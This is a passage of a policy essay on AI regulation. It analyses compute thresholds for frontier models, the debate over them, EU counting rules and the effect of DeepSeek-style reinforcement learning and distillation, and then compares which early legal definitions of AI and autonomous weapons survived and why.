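A developer has to reserve chips and plan a large training run in advance, so it knows how much compute it will use before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler point out that an early estimate lets a company protect the model against theft during training. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or of learning that it will.

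A compute threshold also leaves less to argue about than a description of dangerous capabilities. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article that is otherwise cautious about the measure, argues that a qualitative test with several parts would cause too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A company that rents its chips can't easily hide a large training run, because the cloud provider can confirm how much computing it sold without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also harder to game than a capability test. A company could make its model do badly on a particular test, but using less training compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model.

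Small developers benefit from a compute threshold because they can't cross it by accident. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ and $70 million for one of 10²⁶. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and failed experiments. The European Commission gives a higher figure for 10²⁵, tens of millions of euros. The threshold protects small developers less as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so companies with less money become able to cross the same threshold over time.

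### Hooker's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique in July 2024. According to ABC News, she called thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and saw no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Other critics objected to regulating models by size at all. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of size 10²⁶.

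Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and then to choose precautions based on tests of those models. They also admitted that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

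The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests, and mainly disagreed about how quickly the measure would become less useful. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual. They also recommended counting only pre-training, the long first run on general text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in nearly all the cases they knew of.

### Capability gained below the line

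DeepSeek's results from January 2025 are hard to reconcile with that expectation. Its V3 model solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students. DeepSeek then trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training rewards the correct ones. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71%. By DeepSeek's later figures, the reinforcement learning took less than 4% as much chip time as V3's original training. When R1-Zero answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7% with no more training.

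DeepSeek also used answers from R1, the finished version, to train smaller distilled models. One with about seven billion parameters solved 55.5% of the same problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The small model's own training probably took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's at 3.8 × 10²⁵. A mathematics competition doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and GPT-4o was better at many other tasks. But R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, although its training compute was below the EU's threshold and Epoch AI believes o1's was above it.

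Within weeks, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the thresholds. They do so in different ways. Reinforcement learning is still training, so a law can count the compute it uses, as California's does. Counting it matters more as developers use more compute at this stage. In July 2025 xAI presented figures suggesting that it used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. On those figures, Heim and Koessler's recommended method would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

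A bigger gap is the compute a model uses after release, which neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counted, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026). Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, though DeepSeek's 64 attempts per question support the general claim. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so a model has used as much compute in operation as in training once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which a popular model can easily do.

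Even so, Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen. This seems right, because the most capable general models still come from companies that can afford very large training runs. The DeepSeek results show that a model below the threshold can be capable, so a regulator should not treat low training compute as evidence of safety.

### How Europe counts compute

A numerical definition needs rules about what to count. Under the AI Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning, which is more than Heim and Koessler recommended counting. A developer can estimate the total from the model's size and amount of training data, as in the formula above, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

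According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the compute count for a distilled model must include the compute used to train the original. The same applies to a quantised model, which a developer has compressed by storing its parameters less precisely. On this reading, a small model that learned to hack from a much larger one could exceed the EU's threshold because the larger model's training compute is included in its count, and the Commission would not have to designate it separately.

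The rule for modified models is looser. A company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

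If a company had taken V3 and repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, it would have used a few per cent of the original compute, far less than a third, but raised the model's score in the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the risk it poses. A regulator could therefore still treat the company as a provider, although it would not count as one under the one-third rule alone.

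The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is.

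### How many models pass each line

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Clark's prediction had therefore held up better than Hacker's worry that the threshold would cover almost nobody.

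Most of these figures are uncertain because developers, who can easily measure their own training compute, often don't publish the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For some of the others, it estimated compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it.

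Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If that is right, the EU's upper tier will include many more than the few most advanced models its drafters intended it to cover.

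### Whether the lines have moved

| Line | Where it first appeared | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US executive order, October 2023 | Order revoked in January 2025; same number in three states' laws |
| 10²³ for biological models | US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked with the order; not in the states' shared definition |
| 10²⁵ for systemic risk | EU compromise, December 2023 | Unchanged |
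| 10²³ for general-purpose models | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Raised from 10²² in the draft |

Only one threshold has been raised, and the European Commission raised it before it took effect. The Commission had based its draft figure partly on small research models from universities and non-profit groups. After a consultation, it decided that these were not typical of the models the law was meant to cover.

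Governments have also pressed the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

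The threshold could reasonably be raised or lowered. Article 51 of the AI Act provides for amendments that keep it in step with "the state of the art". If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since December 2023, a threshold that kept pace with them would now be 64 times higher, at 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the aim is instead to cover any model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the threshold should have fallen as training methods improved. It would now be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP if the compute required halves every eight months, which is close to estimates for language models up to 2023. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so no single number can identify both the most advanced models and all the models that are dangerous by the standards of 2023.

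Training compute has therefore persisted as a measure more clearly than the first threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU adopted the measure within weeks of the American order but set its threshold ten times lower. Chinese scholars had also listed compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in an early draft law by 2024. Within the United States, 10²⁶ has survived in the order's own words, but no state has seriously tried to replace it, and a legislature can easily copy a number. The case for lock-in is stronger for 10²⁵, which has survived so far even though several governments and experts have asked the Commission to change it and no consensus rule protects it. Any new threshold may also be set in FLOP. Developers can also budget a model's cost in advance, but SB 1047's cost test, which ABC News puts at $100 million or more, only supplemented its compute threshold. The European Commission prefers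 compute to separate limits on a model's size and its training data because compute combines the two in one number.

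## Which early definitions lasted, and why

Governments have kept some early definitions of AI almost word for word and have changed or dropped others. The table compares eight definitions. The years run from first publication to the law, report or draft standard that adopted or rejected the term.

| Term | First publisher | Where it was settled | Years | What survived | Who tried to change it | What fell outside |
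|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Select and engage" | Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, 2012 | GGE report, 2026 | 14 | Wording, with "identify" added | The GGE's chair, who wanted only two verbs | Software that recommends targets |
| "Lethal" | Christof Heyns, 2013 | GGE report, 2026 | 13 | Wording | The ICRC and many states | Weapons that cannot kill |
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36, 2013 | GGE report, 2026 | 13 | Part of the idea | The United States, Israel and others | A ban on weapons without it |
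| "AI system" | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 5 | Wording, after a revision | The EU, then the OECD itself | Simple rule-based programs, as the EU reads it |
| "Risk" as an effect on objectives | ISO, 2009 | European draft standard, 2026 | 17 | Neither wording nor idea | The European Parliament and JTC 21 | Harm to others that costs the company nothing |
| "High-risk" AI | European Commission, 2020 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 4 | The name, and judging by use | EU governments and the European Parliament | A chatbot's ability to hack |
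| "Frontier model" | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | California's SB 53, 2025 | 2 | The name | Nearly every later author | Biological design tools, small distilled models |
| 10²⁶ operations | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | California's SB 53, 2025 | 2 | The number | No state so far | Ability gained after training |

Four of the eight early definitions kept their wording: "select and engage", "lethal", "AI system" and 10²⁶. The 10²⁶ figure is weaker evidence than "lethal" that early definitions last, because it is only a few years old and no state has tried to replace it. Many states tried to remove "lethal" and failed.

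The last column is open to dispute. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, agrees that the rolling text's description leaves out software that helps commanders choose targets. But it also reports an argument that the GGE's mandate covers such software, because the mandate refers to technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons.

### Being first and its rivals

Being first did not decide which definitions lasted. Britain's doctrine note on autonomous weapons came out a year before the Pentagon's directive, and the European Commission's expert group defined AI five months before the OECD did, but none of the main laws or treaty texts uses either of these earlier definitions. The Pentagon and the OECD seem to have come first partly because their definitions lasted. ISO's definition of risk is not further evidence against a first-mover advantage, because the definition that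 replaced it was older.

Publishing a definition first may do more to set the subject of negotiations than to set their wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* credits Richard Moyes of Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control" and describes the phrase as a focus of the UN debate. In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was still arguing about control, but it had stopped using the word "meaningful".

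Power explains more of what happened at the end of the September 2026 talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards. During one closed meeting, the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers were out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

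The deleted text required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked users to take ethics into account, and required people to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. Tan adds that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several similar provisions. The United States helped remove safeguards that resembled its own policy, so writing early rules did not commit it to defending them.

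Power explains the AI Act's definition less well. The EU had a market of about 450 million people and its own definition, built on a list of techniques, but it replaced that definition with wording from a non-binding OECD recommendation. The OECD's members include the United States and most EU countries, so powerful states helped write that wording, but nobody forced the EU to adopt it. Power had limits in Geneva too, where states could use a veto to remove words more easily than to add them. In March 2026, for example, the United States could not get "good faith human judgement and care" accepted.

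Vague words appeal to governments that want to agree without giving anything up. Løvold reports that at the Review Conference in November 2026, the proposed treaty went from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol", then to an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding parts and was presumed to be a protocol, and finally to "an instrument", the loosest of the four. But vagueness alone was not enough to make a term last. "Framework protocol" lasted less than a day, and nobody seemed to know what it was.

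The compute thresholds are the strongest evidence against the idea that definitions last because they are vague. The 10²⁶ threshold is the most exact definition in the table, yet three American states have adopted it unchanged. "Meaningful human control" was vague, but its wording did not last. Article 36 had deliberately left open how much control the phrase required, but governments could see that it would commit them to some control.

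A phrase may also last because it is the natural description. Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon published "select and engage" within two days of each other, probably independently. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the laws of war at West Point, calls selecting a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. This ability separates such weapons from software that advises a person and from weapons that only deliver force to a target somebody has already chosen. Nigeria likewise praised paragraph 25 as "technologically neutral", according to a United Nations transcript.

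What counts as a natural description can change. Sun and colleagues found that the meaning of "model" shifted as the technology changed, not because anyone set out to refine the definition. The 10²⁶ threshold is a round number, not a natural description of anything dangerous.

OECD governments rewrote nearly every clause of their definition within five years, while states in Geneva could not remove one adjective in thirteen years. The consensus rule doesn't explain this difference either, because the OECD also needs its members' agreement to adopt a recommendation. The most likely reason is that changing the OECD's text did not require any member to give up a weapon or accept a legal duty.

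A definition seems to last if other drafters can easily copy it, or if a party that would lose from a change can block it. "Select and engage" had both advantages. The number 10²⁶ was mainly easy to copy, while "lethal" was mainly protected by a party that could block a change.

### The definitions that failed

A table of well-known terms makes early publication look more effective than it is, because people seldom write the history of a definition that disappeared. At least ten other early definitions competed in the same fields and lost:

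- Britain's 2011 test of whether a weapon understands its commander's intent;
- China's five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, from 2018;
- the 2018 definition by the European Commission's experts, based on intelligent behaviour;
- Germany's five-level risk pyramid of 2019;
- the European Commission's 2021 list of AI techniques;
- Canada's "high-impact" systems of 2022, which the bill left undefined;
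- the Council of Europe's draft of January 2023, based on functions associated with human intelligence;
- the danger-based definition of frontier AI from July 2023;
- the Frontier Model Forum's first definition, from the same month;
- the American threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, from October 2023.

With these ten included, four of eighteen early definitions kept their wording, rather than four of eight. The true share is probably lower, since ministries must have abandoned many drafts without leaving a public record.

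Eight of the ten early definitions had a fault that opponents could easily point to. Three depended on whether a machine resembled a thinking person, which is hard for an official to check. The British test, China's list and the Forum's definition covered little or nothing that existed. The Commission's list covered almost all software. Nobody could tell in advance what Canada's term or the danger-based definition would cover.

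The German pyramid and the biological threshold had no such obvious fault. The Commission wanted fewer levels than Germany did, and the threshold lapsed with the executive order that contained it.

Most of the surviving definitions refer to something that outsiders can at least partly observe, such as what a weapon does or how much computing a company bought. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight than to predict. But the terms "identify" and "infers" also survived, and neither is easy to check.

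### Clauses that keep a definition open

Drafters know that their definitions may go out of date, and most of these texts include a way to change them. The simplest is paragraph 25(c) of the GGE's report. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the description was "without prejudice to any future understanding" and to its "potential modification" under this clause. The clause also mentioned "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but not the possible inclusion of others, and it set no date or procedure for revising the description.

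Türkiye relied on the clause the day the GGE adopted its report, according to a United Nations transcript. It did so to limit what it was accepting, not to improve the wording. A week later, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the description "seeks to withstand the test of time", according to a United Nations transcript. States that share his hope have little reason to use the clause.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation called for a report to its governing council within five years. Members changed the definition before that report was due, so the deadline alone didn't produce the new wording, though it may have made a revision easier to start.

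Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within one of the eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Adding a ninth area would take a new law. Under Article 51, the Commission can also change the compute threshold. It makes either change through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

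In Geneva, a single objection keeps the old text, whereas in Brussels a change takes effect unless a majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments blocks it. But only the Commission can start the process, and it does not appear to have used either power, even though several governments and experts have asked it to revise the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update its definitions of "frontier model" and the two terms for developers. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature then decides whether to make the changes. Because the department is supposed to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, it may well recommend raising the threshold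 as training runs grow.

ISO reviews every standard at least once every five years, when national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The AI vocabulary dates from July 2022, so its first full review is due in 2027. SC 42 can amend the vocabulary between reviews, but so far it has added new terms without changing the phrase "human-defined objectives".

The Pentagon has a similar rule, which requires it to reissue or cancel a directive within ten years. In January 2023 it revised the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, removing only the word "human" from the main sentence of the definition. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. Tan reports that the government had not published one by late September.

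The OECD and the Pentagon both had deadlines, and both revised their texts. The GGE's clause and the Commission's powers have no deadline, and nobody seems to have used them to change a definition. Two cases are too few to prove that deadlines lead to revisions, and the Pentagon's revision changed very little. The reviews in California and at ISO will provide two more cases in 2027.

### Why revising a source does not revise its copies

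When a legislature copies a definition such as the OECD's into a statute, the wording stays the same until the legislature votes again, even if the OECD later improves its definition. Lawmakers could instead refer to the OECD's definition "as amended", but that would let an outside body change their law.

American federal agencies work with two old definitions of AI, and neither is the OECD's current one. Congress first defined AI in a 2018 defence act, partly by comparing machines with people. In 2020 it adopted the OECD's 2019 wording so that the whole government could use one definition. But Nathan Walker, in the handbook by Custis and colleagues, finds that a 2022 statute and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the 2018 definition. The OECD has since replaced the wording that Congress copied.

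Walker's own correction would add another version, because he wants Congress to write "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD has never used. Even specialists can lose track of the versions. In the same handbook, Custis lists the EU's AI Act among the texts that use the OECD's 2019 definition, although most of the Act's wording follows the 2023 revision.

The states' compute thresholds could diverge in the same way. Suppose California raises its threshold, and New York and Illinois each have an independent 50% chance of adopting the new one within a year. The chance that all three states match at the end of that year is ½ × ½, or one in four.

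Wording that has been copied into other documents can also outlast the original, as the 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the executive order. If the Pentagon drops "select and engage" from its next directive, paragraph 25 will still contain the phrase.

### Advice from scholars

Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, people define AI for three purposes: to understand the technology, to understand its role in society, or to regulate it. The cases suggest that a definition written for one purpose works poorly when used for another. The OECD's definition of "model" and ISO's definition of "risk" both fitted European law badly for this reason.

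Choosing a definition to fit its purpose is sound advice for whoever writes the final law, but it helps early publishers less because they can't control what others will use their words for. Article 36 wanted to start a discussion about control, and the Pentagon wanted to decide which weapons needed senior approval, so neither was writing for a treaty.

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and read policy documents around 2019. Researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does, while policymakers tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. The paper warns that such comparisons favour imagined future systems over those already in use. Britain's 2011 test had this fault, and the other two failed definitions based on human-like thought or behaviour were also dropped in favour of functional ones. The American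 definition of 2018 is an exception that survives mainly because later documents still cite it.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett goes further, arguing that laws should not use the term "AI" to set their scope at all, because any sufficiently precise definition would cover too much or too little. He proposes that lawmakers instead name the main sources of the risk they want to reduce, which may be techniques (such as reinforcement learning), uses (such as facial recognition) or capabilities (such as acting on the physical world).

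Of these three approaches, defining by use has lasted best. The EU's high-risk list kept its eight areas through three years of negotiation, and other countries copied the method. The Commission's list of techniques lasted less than three years, but it was meant to define AI in general, so this is not a fair test of Schuett's proposal. Several laws refer to capabilities, but legislators usually add a compute threshold because nobody can test a model before it exists.

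Against Schuett's advice, the EU kept "AI system" as the term that sets the Act's scope, and used narrower terms such as "high-risk" within it. This works well enough for a spam filter but badly for a benefits calculator, which may be too simple to count as an AI system and so fall outside the Act however much harm it does. Schuett's approach would start from the harm to claimants, regardless of how sophisticated the program is.

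Sun and colleagues also cite Tomić and Štimac (2025), who consider the AI Act's definition too conceptual to apply in practice and would add an operational one, based on features that every AI system should have: decision models, data and an interface. A concrete test is easier to apply but can go out of date sooner. The EU's rules for the most capable models already combine a lasting concept, "high-impact capabilities", with a test that the Commission can replace, 10²⁵ operations. This works only if the Commission replaces the test when it no longer matches the concept.
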